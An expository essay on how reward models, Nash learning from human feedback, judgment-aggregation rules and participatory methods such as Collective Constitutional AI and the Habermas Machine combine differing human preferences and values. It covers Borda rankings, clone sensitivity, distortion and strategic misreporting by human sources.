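Reward models usually rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer *y* to answer *z* depends only on the difference between their scores:

probability = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent and a lead of 2 about 88 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

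To see what this does when people disagree, suppose that the developer has unlimited comparisons, that every pair of answers comes up equally often, and that each answer can have any score at all. Let *P*(*y*, *z*) be the share of people who prefer *y* to *z*. The best scores minimise

loss = −Σ *P*(*y*, *z*) log σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), summed over all ordered pairs

At the minimum, a small change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to *r*(*y*) to zero gives

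Σ σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = Σ *P*(*y*, *z*), summed over all rivals *z*

The right side is *y*'s Borda score multiplied by the number of rivals. The left side is the model's prediction of that total. If we count each answer as tied with itself, which adds ½ to both sides, the left side becomes the same increasing function of the reward for every answer. A higher Borda score therefore always means a higher reward, so the reward model ranks answers as the Borda rule would. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, also follows the Borda count.

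Suppose five annotators compare three answers to the question of whether eating meat is wrong. One answer firmly takes a side, one is balanced and one is vague. Three annotators rank them firm, balanced, vague, and the other two rank them balanced, vague, firm. Only differences between rewards matter, so the table sets the firm answer's reward to 0:

| | Share preferring it to firm | To balanced | To vague | Borda score | Fitted reward |
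| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| Vague | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

The firm answer is the Condorcet winner, but the balanced one gets the highest reward. The fitted scores imply that 58 per cent of people prefer the balanced answer to the firm one, when only 40 per cent do. No set of three scores can reproduce all the shares in the table, and the best overall fit reverses the majority preference for this pair.

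The training that follows can turn a small lead into a large one. In the standard formulation, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by e raised to β times its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. β sets how strongly the training pushes towards high rewards. With β = 10, the lead of 0.31 multiplies the balanced answer's probability relative to the firm one's by about 21.

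Borda favours answers that few people rank low. An answer that half the annotators rank first out of ten and the other half rank last has a Borda score of 0.5, while one that everybody ranks second has a score of 0.89. According to Halpern and colleagues, the classic criticism is that this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Someone looking for a fair decision may well want the compromise that nobody ranks last. But this advantage gives a misleading picture of the five annotators, since most of them prefer the firm answer. And if the aim is to find out which answer is right, few people objecting to an answer is weak evidence for it.

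Developers can also change the rule without noticing. Many collect several judgements on each pair and keep only the majority's choice, because they assume the minority's judgements are errors. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting the reward model to these majority labels produces the Copeland ranking instead of the Borda one. The firm answer would then come first in the example.

### Near-duplicate answers

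A Borda score depends on the rivals, so adding copies of a rival can change the order. Suppose annotators compare three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food. Seventy per cent prefer romance to art, 60 per cent prefer romance to food, and 90 per cent prefer art to food. Romance has a Borda score of 0.65 and art 0.60. If a second description of the food is added, with only a few words changed, romance falls to 0.63 and art rises to 0.70, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. Art overtakes romance because its comparison with food, which it wins by a wide margin, now counts twice.

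In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard reward learning has this weakness. They also ran an experiment on the prompt "Describe Paris", in which GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator with different interests. When they trained a reward model on the original descriptions, romance received the highest average reward, but when they added near-duplicates, the highest average reward went to art. They say that this doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. There is some reason to expect it, though, since developers often generate the answers with language models, which tend to produce the same few answers in different words.

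They fix this by weighting each answer by how unusual it is. They represent answers as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer. In their illustration, the space is a square, and answers at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a fourth answer right next to one of those weighted 0.375, the two neighbours have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other answers fall only from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. In the Paris experiment, this kept the average rewards for the three topics roughly the same with and without the duplicates.

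The drawback is that someone has to define similarity. Procaccia and colleagues' proof assumes that nearby answers are worth nearly the same to every annotator, but adding the word "not" can reverse an answer's meaning while barely moving it in the space. An odd answer with no neighbours also gets a large weight, whether or not it deserves one. The same choice arises when a codebook of values contains "honesty", "truthfulness" and "sincerity", because anyone using Borda has to decide whether these are three values or one.

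### Reversing a unanimous preference

If every annotator prefers one answer to another, an unrestricted reward model will give it the higher score, because it also has the higher Borda score. Real reward models have to score answers that nobody has compared yet, so they are restricted to calculating every score from the features of the text with one shared set of parameters. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this restriction can reverse even a unanimous preference in linear reward models, where the score is a weighted sum of the features.

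Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a small example that helps explain why. With numbers filled in, it goes like this. Each answer has two features, and everyone judges answers by adding half of the first feature to the whole of the second:

| | Features | Worth to everyone | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer *a* | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
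| Answer *b* | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Answer *c* | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

Everyone prefers *c* to *b*. Suppose the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1, so more weight on one feature leaves less for the other. Answer *a* differs greatly from both *b* and *c*, mainly in the first feature. The model therefore fits the two comparisons involving *a* best by putting nearly all its weight on that feature. Answers *b* and *c* differ so little that ranking them wrongly hardly adds to the loss. The best weights are about 1.00 and 0.06, which put *b* above *c*.

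Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. Ordinary training often has no explicit limit, but disagreement between annotators can also limit the weights. When people disagree about a pair, training penalizes a large gap between its scores whichever answer scores higher, and this keeps the weights small.

A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the same reversal can occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

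These proofs show that reversals can happen. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured how often they do, using data in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic under discussion. They fitted a linear Bradley-Terry model to 500 groups at a time, and it reversed 2.2 per cent of the unanimous preferences and 22.7 per cent of the other majority preferences. The second figure is less worrying than it looks, because Borda sometimes goes against a majority by design. Borda never goes against a unanimous preference, so the 2.2 per cent must come from the restricted model or the way they fitted it.

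Nasipuri and colleagues' own method searches directly for weights that contradict as few of these preferences as possible. It reduced the two rates to 0.4 and 1.7 per cent. Both methods were scored on the same comparisons they were fitted to, so the improvement may be smaller for new statements. Ge and colleagues proposed a different repair in 2024. They fill the ranking one place at a time, in Copeland order, and accept an answer only if some linear reward can put it in that place without reversing a unanimous preference. This always works if a linear reward can represent each annotator's own ranking, which is a strong assumption about people.

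Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training but change the comparisons. They prove that a linear reward model respects unanimity if the compared answers differ equally often in every direction of the feature space and always by the same distance. Developers can equalise the distances by rescaling, but covering every direction may require many more comparisons. Even then, the reward model can go against a majority.

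Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that large groups are rarely unanimous, and they apply their results mainly to training in which the sources are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each principle counts as a vote for the answer that better fits it. With two or three sources, unanimity is common. An answer that is both less helpful and more harmful than another could then receive the higher reward.

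### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose we want the answer with the highest average utility, where each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1 and the scales are comparable. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, so they prefer *y* to *z* with probability σ(β(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*))), where β measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. With β = 5, someone chooses an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99 per cent of the time, and an answer worth 0.1 over the same alternative about 62 per cent of the time. A utility difference ten times as large moves the probability only about four times as far from 50 per cent, so strong preferences have less influence than they should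 when the goal is to maximise average utility.

This can hide the best answer completely. Suppose about 20 per cent of people give one answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the remaining 80 per cent give that answer 0 and every other answer 0.1. With β = 5, the few strong preferences and the many weak ones balance, so in any pair, each answer is chosen 50 per cent of the time. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.20, and the others have only 0.08. But if each person makes just one comparison, the data look the same whichever answer is special, so no rule can identify it better than by guessing.

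Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss by *distortion*, which is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. Their bounds depend on the quantity

*D* = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

which is close to β/2 when β is large:

| Method | Distortion | With β = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
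| Any rule, one comparison per person, many answers | At least *D* | At least 2.5 |
| Maximal lotteries | *D* | 2.5 |
| Borda | More than *D*, at most *D*² | At most 6.4 |

For large β, Borda's distortion is at least about β, which is twice that of maximal lotteries. The same reasoning applies to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models in which users choose between the answers of two unnamed models. Gölz and colleagues warn that, because the ranking comes from a single Bradley-Terry fit, the top model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

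Training usually penalises a language model for moving far from its original behaviour, and this can make matters much worse. In a case adapted from Gölz and colleagues' proof, there are three answers and β is again 5:

| | Utility for 95% of people | Utility for 5% of people | Average utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer *a* | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Answer *b* | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Answer *c* | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

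Suppose *c* appears in the comparisons 100 times as often as *a* or *b*. Then the rewards of *a* and *b* depend almost entirely on how often people choose them over *c*. People choose *b* over *c* 5.6 per cent of the time, because a few people like *b* very much, and *a* over *c* only 4.2 per cent of the time, so *b* gets the higher reward. This would be harmless if the language model could learn to answer *c*. But if the model almost never gives that answer at first, and the penalty keeps it from changing much, the choice is effectively between *a* and *b*. The training then favours *b*, although 69 per cent of people would choose *a* over *b* and the average utility of *a* is nearly four times that of *b*. Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially with β.

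These are all worst cases, and a typical loss may be much smaller. The exponential result also requires a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the language model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad the distortion can be when the two match.

Asking each person for a second comparison recovers some of the missing information. In the example with the special answer, suppose everyone compares it with two of the others. About 31 per cent of people will choose it both times, because the enthusiasts almost always do, compared with 25 per cent if everybody were indifferent. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that when people's preferences are linear in the features of the answers, one comparison per person is enough to estimate the population's average preferences but not how much people differ, while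 two are enough to recover the whole distribution.

With one comparison per person, a population in which everyone is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. This matters to anyone who cares about more than average utility. Halpern and colleagues imagine one answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 and another that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would choose the first.

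A second comparison from each person is easy to collect, but developers have to record which judgements came from the same person and use a rule that accounts for this. Borda and maximal lotteries don't account for it, and Gölz and colleagues show that their distortion remains at least *D* however many comparisons each person makes.

### Learning without a single score

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent a cycle. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead uses a model trained to predict how likely people are to prefer one answer to another. The language model then learns by competing against versions of itself to produce the answer that people would prefer. The goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, at which no rival way of answering would win more than half of the comparisons on average.

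For a single prompt with a fixed set of answers and no penalty for change, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery. If three answers form an even cycle, as they do in the rankings of Sources A, B and C, each would get a probability of one third. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning keeps its distortion of *D* even when a penalty holds the language model close to its original behaviour, as long as we compare the model with alternatives that stay equally close. In the case with the rare answer *c*, Nash learning would favour *a* over *b* because it uses the direct comparison between them.

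Nash learning also has drawbacks. When there is a cycle, it can answer the same question differently on different occasions, which may be fine for a poem but is awkward for moral advice. Adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-copy can, however close it is. The method also doesn't produce a list of scores, so it is better suited to a developer who needs a working system than to someone who wants to publish a composite profile.

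When there is no cycle, Nash learning selects the answer the majority prefers. Without constraints, the language model would always give the firm answer on eating meat, which three of the five annotators like best and the other two like least. Borda would choose the balanced answer, which nobody ranks last. Nash learning has the better worst-case guarantee for average utility, but the balanced answer would have higher average utility here if the three who prefer the firm answer barely care and the other two find it offensive. One comparison per person isn't enough to tell whether that is the case.

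## Consistency and strategic reporting

Majority cycles are one case of a wider problem. Value judgements often depend on one another, and a rule that combines them one at a time can produce a contradiction even when every source is consistent. Suppose three sources consider whether doctors may prescribe placebos, treatments with no active ingredient. All three agree that deception is the only possible objection, so prescribing placebos is wrong if placebos deceive patients and it is always wrong to deceive patients for their own good. Otherwise, prescribing them is acceptable.

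| | Principle: deceiving patients for their own good is always wrong | Application: placebos deceive patients | Verdict: placebos are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source N | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source P | Yes | No | No |
| Source Q | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Source P thinks doctors can tell patients what they are getting, and Source Q thinks a kind deception is sometimes right. Two of the three sources accept the principle, two accept the application, and two reject the verdict that follows from them, a combination of views that no single source holds.

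Philip Pettit named this the *discursive dilemma* in 2001. Legal scholars already knew it from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager's work on courts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces similar observations back to Siméon Denis Poisson in 1837. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) gives an example in which two of three judges find that there was a contract and two find a breach, yet two rule for the defendant. A court must give reasons that support its verdict, so it can't just publish all three majorities. Anyone who builds a composite containing both general principles and judgements about cases faces the same problem.

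### Numbers that do not fit together

Means and medians can also break links that every source accepts. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two:

| | Productivity (€ thousand) | Workers (million) | GDP (€ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
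| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Mean | 103 | 30 | 3,016 |

Each expert's figures satisfy the equation, but the medians and means do not. The median productivity and workforce imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, while the median GDP is €2,900 billion, and the mean productivity and workforce imply €3,090 billion, while the mean GDP is €3,016 billion.

Value profiles also contain products when someone multiplies a value's weight by an option's rating on that value. For the four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing, multiplying the mean weight of safety by the mean safety ratings gives 1.5 for sharing and about 1.3 for the car. If each friend multiplies first, the products average about 1.7 and 1.1, a much larger lead for sharing. The lead is larger because the two friends who care most about safety also think sharing is safer, and averaging weights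 and ratings separately loses that connection.

The mean does preserve links that involve only addition. Suppose three sources each divide 100 points between honesty, loyalty and fairness:

| | Honesty | Loyalty | Fairness | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source R | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Source S | 50 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Source T | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Mean | 40 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 100 |
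| Median | 50 | 30 | 40 | 120 |

The means add up to 100, but the medians add up to 120. Averaging also removes the contradiction about placebos if we count yes as 1 and no as 0. The means are then 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Dietrich and List (2023) point out in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* that these are coherent as probabilities. A composite meant only to describe the sources can report such shares. The contradiction returns when someone turns every share above one half into a yes.

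### Six conditions that no rule can meet

Dietrich and List's 2026 paper shows that the trouble isn't peculiar to means, medians and majorities. They set six conditions for a rule:

- *Universality*: the rule accepts any combination of consistent profiles.
- *Collective rationality*: the composite is consistent and covers every issue.
- *Anonymity*: the result doesn't change if sources swap profiles.
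- *Pairwise neutrality*: when the sources are split between two profiles, the rule has no built-in preference for either. If a set of sources can win with the first profile against the second, the same set can win with the second against the first.
- *Issuewise independence*: the composite's judgement on an issue depends only on the sources' judgements on that issue.
- *Reinforcement monotonicity*: if a source changes its profile to match the composite, the composite stays the same.

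Dietrich and List prove that no rule meets all six if some set of judgements on three or more issues is inconsistent but becomes consistent when we remove any one of them. For example, productivity of €100,000, a workforce of 30 million and a GDP of €2,000 billion cannot all be true, although any two of them could be. The placebo questions and the division of 100 points between three values also fit this description.

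When sources rate each value separately from 0 to 10, a source's rating of honesty puts no limit on its rating of loyalty. With an odd number of sources, taking the median for each value meets all six conditions. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to separate ratings, but the sources no longer have to trade one value against another.

Dietrich and List consider the first four conditions hard to give up and the last two more doubtful. One of the last two prevents the experts' views on productivity from affecting the group's estimate of GDP, and it is unclear why they shouldn't affect it. The mean violates the other, reinforcement monotonicity, in a way that looks harmless. If half the sources say 10 and half say 20, the mean is 15. When one source switches from 10 to 15, the mean rises slightly above 15. The main reason to keep both conditions is that they protect a rule from strategic reporting.

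### Why sources exaggerate

Suppose five sources rate privacy 6, 6, 7, 7 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The mean is 7. The source that rates it 9 can pull the mean up to 7.2 by reporting 10, and the two that rate it 6 can pull the mean down by reporting 0. If the sources keep adjusting their reports, they can end up with two zeros and three tens. The mean is then 6, and no source can bring the mean closer to its own true rating by changing its report. The exaggeration shifts the composite and makes five fairly similar sources look sharply divided.

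Under the median, the source that rates privacy 9 cannot raise the result by exaggerating. The median of the honest reports is 7, and 9 is already above it, so reporting 10 changes nothing. Reporting less than 7 would lower the median, moving it further from the source's own rating.

Dietrich and List call a rule *manipulable* if a source that disagrees with the composite on some issue can ever move it towards its own view by misreporting. They prove that a rule that accepts all consistent profiles avoids this only if it satisfies both doubtful conditions. For example, if the estimate of GDP also depends on reports about the workforce, an expert can shift it by misreporting the workforce. The harmless-looking change in the mean also makes manipulation possible, because once the mean has risen above 15, a source whose true rating is 15 can bring it back by reporting 10.

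Together, the two results imply that when three or more issues constrain one another in this way, no rule can meet the first four conditions and also be safe from manipulation. The median is safe but can produce an inconsistent profile, and repairing the inconsistency while keeping the other conditions lets sources gain by misreporting.

Dropping the requirements of anonymity and neutrality doesn't help with probabilities. Dietrich and List (2023) prove that unless the probabilities concern a single proposition and its negation, every non-manipulable rule either follows one person or sometimes overrides a complete consensus. They show that a non-manipulable rule that respects consensus must be a weighted average, but people can manipulate any weighted average by overstating their views unless one person has all the weight. The result also applies to three weights that add up to 100, because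 they obey the same arithmetic as the probabilities of three mutually exclusive events.

Dietrich and List stressed in 2007 that an opportunity to manipulate is different from an incentive to do so. An old text offers no opportunity to exaggerate because it is already written. Someone answering an anonymous survey could exaggerate, but may not know what the others are saying or what the result will be used for. Ministries negotiating a joint statement of priorities are more worrying, because they know one another's positions and care about the outcome.

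A weaker protection against misreporting may be enough. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) requires only that no source can bring the composite as a whole closer to its own division by misreporting, where distance is the sum of the gaps over all items. Its method adds imaginary reports, called *phantoms*, to the real ones. In the *independent markets* version, there is one more phantom than there are sources, and the phantoms are evenly spaced from 0 up to a movable top value. The method takes the median for each item and raises the top value until the medians add up to 100.

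For Sources R, S and T, this happens when the phantoms are at 0, 17.5, 35 and 52.5. In order, the seven numbers for honesty are 0, 10, 17.5, 35, 50, 52.5 and 60, so honesty gets 35. Loyalty gets 30 and fairness gets 35. If the group used the mean, Source S could reduce its total gap from 33.3 to 26.7 by reporting (60, 0, 40), but with the phantoms the same false report changes nothing. Source R can still raise honesty from 35 to 40 by reporting (100, 0, 0), but this moves loyalty and fairness away from its true view and increases its total gap from 70 to 80.

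Independent markets is also proportional. If six of ten sources give all their points to honesty, three to loyalty and one to fairness, the result is (60, 30, 10). However, another composite may sometimes be closer to one source and no further from any other. Freeman and colleagues prove that only one rule in their family always avoids this defect. That rule minimises the total gap between the composite and the sources, but many people would think it favours majorities too much. If 100 sources give all their points to honesty and 99 give all theirs to loyalty, honesty gets all the points.

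### Premises, distances and open questions

The medians need no repair if one source holds the median position on every issue, because they are then that source's profile, which is consistent. Dietrich and List show that this always happens with an odd number of sources if any two of them differ in the same direction on every issue. Whether one source holds every median is easy to check. None of the three economic experts does, since Expert 3 has the median productivity and workforce but Expert 1 has the median GDP.

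When the medians or majorities do conflict, whoever builds the composite has to give something up. Suppose thirteen sources answer the placebo questions, five of them like Source N, four like P and four like Q. Nine accept the principle, nine accept the application and eight reject the verdict. The available repairs lead to different composites:

| Method | Principle | Application | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
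| Separate majorities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Premises first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict only | Open | Open | No |
| Nearest consistent profile | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More than two-thirds | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Unanimity | Open | Open | Open |

A *premise-based* rule takes a vote or a median on some issues and derives the rest. It gives up independence, and here it overrides the eight sources that consider placebos acceptable. Someone also has to choose the premises. In this example any two of the majority judgements imply that the third is false, so someone who starts from the application and the verdict would conclude that deceiving patients for their own good isn't always wrong. People also argue this way when they reject a moral principle because of what it implies about a case. The choice affects numerical results too. Deriving GDP from the other medians gives a workforce of 26 million,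 while deriving the workforce from median productivity and GDP gives 27.4 million. Dietrich and List recommend the method mainly where it is clear which issues depend on which, and in ethics people often dispute this.

Sources can also misreport their judgements on the premises to change the verdict. In the original group of three, Source P accepts the principle but thinks placebos are acceptable. If P pretends to reject the principle, the majority rejects it too, and the derived verdict becomes the one P wants. Dietrich and List found that premise-based voting is safe from this kind of manipulation only when people are "reason-oriented", meaning that they care about the group's judgements on the premises. Voting on the verdict alone is much less vulnerable, but it provides no reasons. They also showed that if people care only about the verdict, the two procedures lead to the same judgements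 once everyone votes strategically. In that case, the premises in the composite are poor evidence of what anyone believes.

A *distance-based* rule chooses the consistent profile that requires the fewest changes to the sources' answers. With the thirteen sources, accepting all three statements requires 16 changes, and the next best profiles require 18. The rule treats every issue alike, so nobody has to decide which issues count as premises, but profiles can tie. The profiles of the original three sources all tie for first place, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with an equivalent court case.

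The result also depends on how someone writes the list of issues. Suppose it contains a fourth statement, "doctors should not prescribe placebos", which every source treats as equivalent to the verdict. Accepting everything now requires 24 changes, while calling placebos acceptable and dropping either premise requires 23, so adding a restatement has reversed the verdict. With numerical estimates, someone must also decide how many euros of productivity count as much as a million workers. Because the rule violates independence, sources can sometimes gain by misreporting.

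The remaining option is to give up completeness and leave disputed issues open. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) studies this option for statements that are true on some interpretations and false on others, and its examples include rival moral theories. The paper looks for a rule that works for any consistent and complete profiles, treats each statement separately, and produces a composite containing everything that its judgements logically imply. The rule must also adopt any profile that all sources share and let every source make a difference in some case. If the set of statements is rich enough, the only rule that meets these requirements accepts what the sources unanimously accept and leaves everything else open. This rule is safe from manipulation, but a single dissenter among thousands can keep any issue open. If some sources are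 allowed to have no influence, the alternative is to accept whatever a fixed group of sources agrees on, which gives each member of that group a veto.

A high threshold is less drastic. Let *k* be the size of the largest set of judgements that is inconsistent but becomes consistent if we remove any one of them. List and colleagues show that accepting only the judgements held by more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the sources can't produce a contradiction. For placebos *k* is 3, so the threshold is two-thirds. Any three groups that each include more than two-thirds of the sources must share at least one source, and that source would have to hold all three conflicting judgements.

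Of the thirteen sources, 69 per cent accept the principle and 69 per cent accept the application, but only 62 per cent reject the verdict. The composite therefore accepts both premises and leaves open the verdict they imply. The composite is consistent, but readers who draw the obvious inference will reach a conclusion that most of the sources reject. Anyone who publishes such a composite should warn readers about this.

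For ratings, leaving a matter open can mean reporting a range. Suppose three sources put the right weight for privacy at 4 to 6, 5 to 9 and 2 to 7. The median of the lower ends is 4 and the median of the upper ends is 7, so the composite is 4 to 7. The medians always form a proper range, and Dietrich and List's theorem doesn't apply, because the only constraint, that the lower end can't exceed the upper one, links just two numbers. Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, assumes that sources prefer a range whose ends are closer to those of their own. For an odd number of sources, taking these medians is then the only rule that treats sources alike, gives none of them a reason to misreport, and never picks a range when another would suit some source better and none worse. No rule does all three for an even number of sources.

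Yu also proves that sources can still gain under this rule by coordinating their reports. Ranges don't remove the links between values either. If the weights have to add up to 100, a reader can't choose the upper end of every range.

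## Combining written value statements

A hospital's code might require doctors to be honest with patients, except those who ask not to be told. Neither a rating of honesty nor scores coded from the text would record that exception or the reasons for it. Another approach is to keep the judgements as sentences and have people vote on them, compare them or revise them until enough people accept the result.

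### Voting on short statements

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. They used *constitutional AI*, a training method in which a language model judges possible answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned the public's statements into such a list.

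A sample of 1,002 adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and irrelevant or hateful statements, which reduced 1,127 contributions to 275. Software then sorted the participants by voting pattern into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.

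The researchers ranked the statements by *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the share of one group that agrees by the share of the other that agrees. Suppose the larger group makes up 65 per cent of participants. If 95 per cent of that group and 60 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has about 83 per cent support overall. A statement that 80 per cent of each group accepts has less overall support but a higher group-aware consensus, 0.64 against 0.57.

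No cut-off was obvious, so Huang and colleagues kept the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement needed agreement from about 85 per cent of each group, or from 72.3 per cent of one if the other was unanimous. They then merged similar statements, rewrote each as an instruction to "choose the response that" fits it best, and trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

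The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. These results don't establish that the model followed the public's principles, and Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether it did. A year later, *C3AI* (2025), a paper on how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle.

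A larger problem with using this method to combine values is that the votes, like pairwise comparisons, don't measure how much anything matters to people. Honesty and kindness could both get 90 per cent agreement, and the constitution still wouldn't specify what the chatbot should do when the truth would hurt someone. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus partly answers this objection, because the larger group can't get a statement approved if the smaller one rejects it. But it protects only groups that the software finds. If a religious minority of 3 per cent were scattered across both groups, all its members could oppose a statement and barely lower its score.

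### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, reject averages, popularity votes and searches for common ground because, they argue, these methods discard information about where a value applies and ignore how people's values improve with experience. They propose a *moral graph* instead, in which an arrow points from one value to another that participants consider wiser in a particular situation. The second value is wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the first, because the second clarifies what was important about the first or balances it with something else.

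With funding from OpenAI, the researchers tried this on 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult questions for a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should pay attention to when answering. If someone replied with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked what good thing the slogan protects, or when they had acted on it. It summarised the answers on a *values card*, which the participant could edit. After the researchers merged duplicates, 85 cards remained.

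GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who move from one value to another. In one, a parent who at first focused on inspiring discipline comes to think that igniting a child's curiosity covers everything that matters. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If most readers of a story said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. They then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages, which ranks a value highly if arrows point to it from other highly ranked values. If one participant considers A wiser than B and another considers D wiser than A, both judgements count in D's favour.

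Eighty-nine per cent of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the method would find expertise without anyone naming the experts. Among participants who had faced a decision about abortion themselves, the most common value was "informed autonomy". It rose to the top of the PageRank list as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This result is encouraging, but it concerns only one value in one scenario.

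The graph contained only one small cycle, which the researchers presented as a sign of coherence. However, it had just 100 arrows among the 3,570 possible pairs of its 85 values, so cycles had little opportunity to appear. *OpenAI x DFT*, the team's first report on the trial, also reports that disagreement about direction eliminated only 2 of 71 candidate arrows. This is better evidence of agreement, but the stories may have produced some of that agreement. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Showing other participants an equally persuasive story in the opposite direction would help test this.

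Participants also could judge only the process, not its results, because nobody had trained a model on the graph. The team said in 2024 that it was training one on a larger graph. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the OpenAI programme that funded this project and nine others. They found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions and called for other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

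### Drafting and revising a group statement

Google DeepMind's *Habermas Machine* writes new statements instead of selecting from those that people submit. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

Each group member privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings and showed the group the leading drafts. The members ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system then drafted revised statements, and the members ranked those too.

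The method depends on a rule for combining rankings, even though nobody had to score a value. The researchers chose a rule that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

In 75 groups, members chose between the system's statement and a human mediator's, and preferred the system's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the system would outperform professionals. In other groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. They also preferred revisions that took account of their criticisms to revisions that ignored them, so they weren't simply favouring the later statement.

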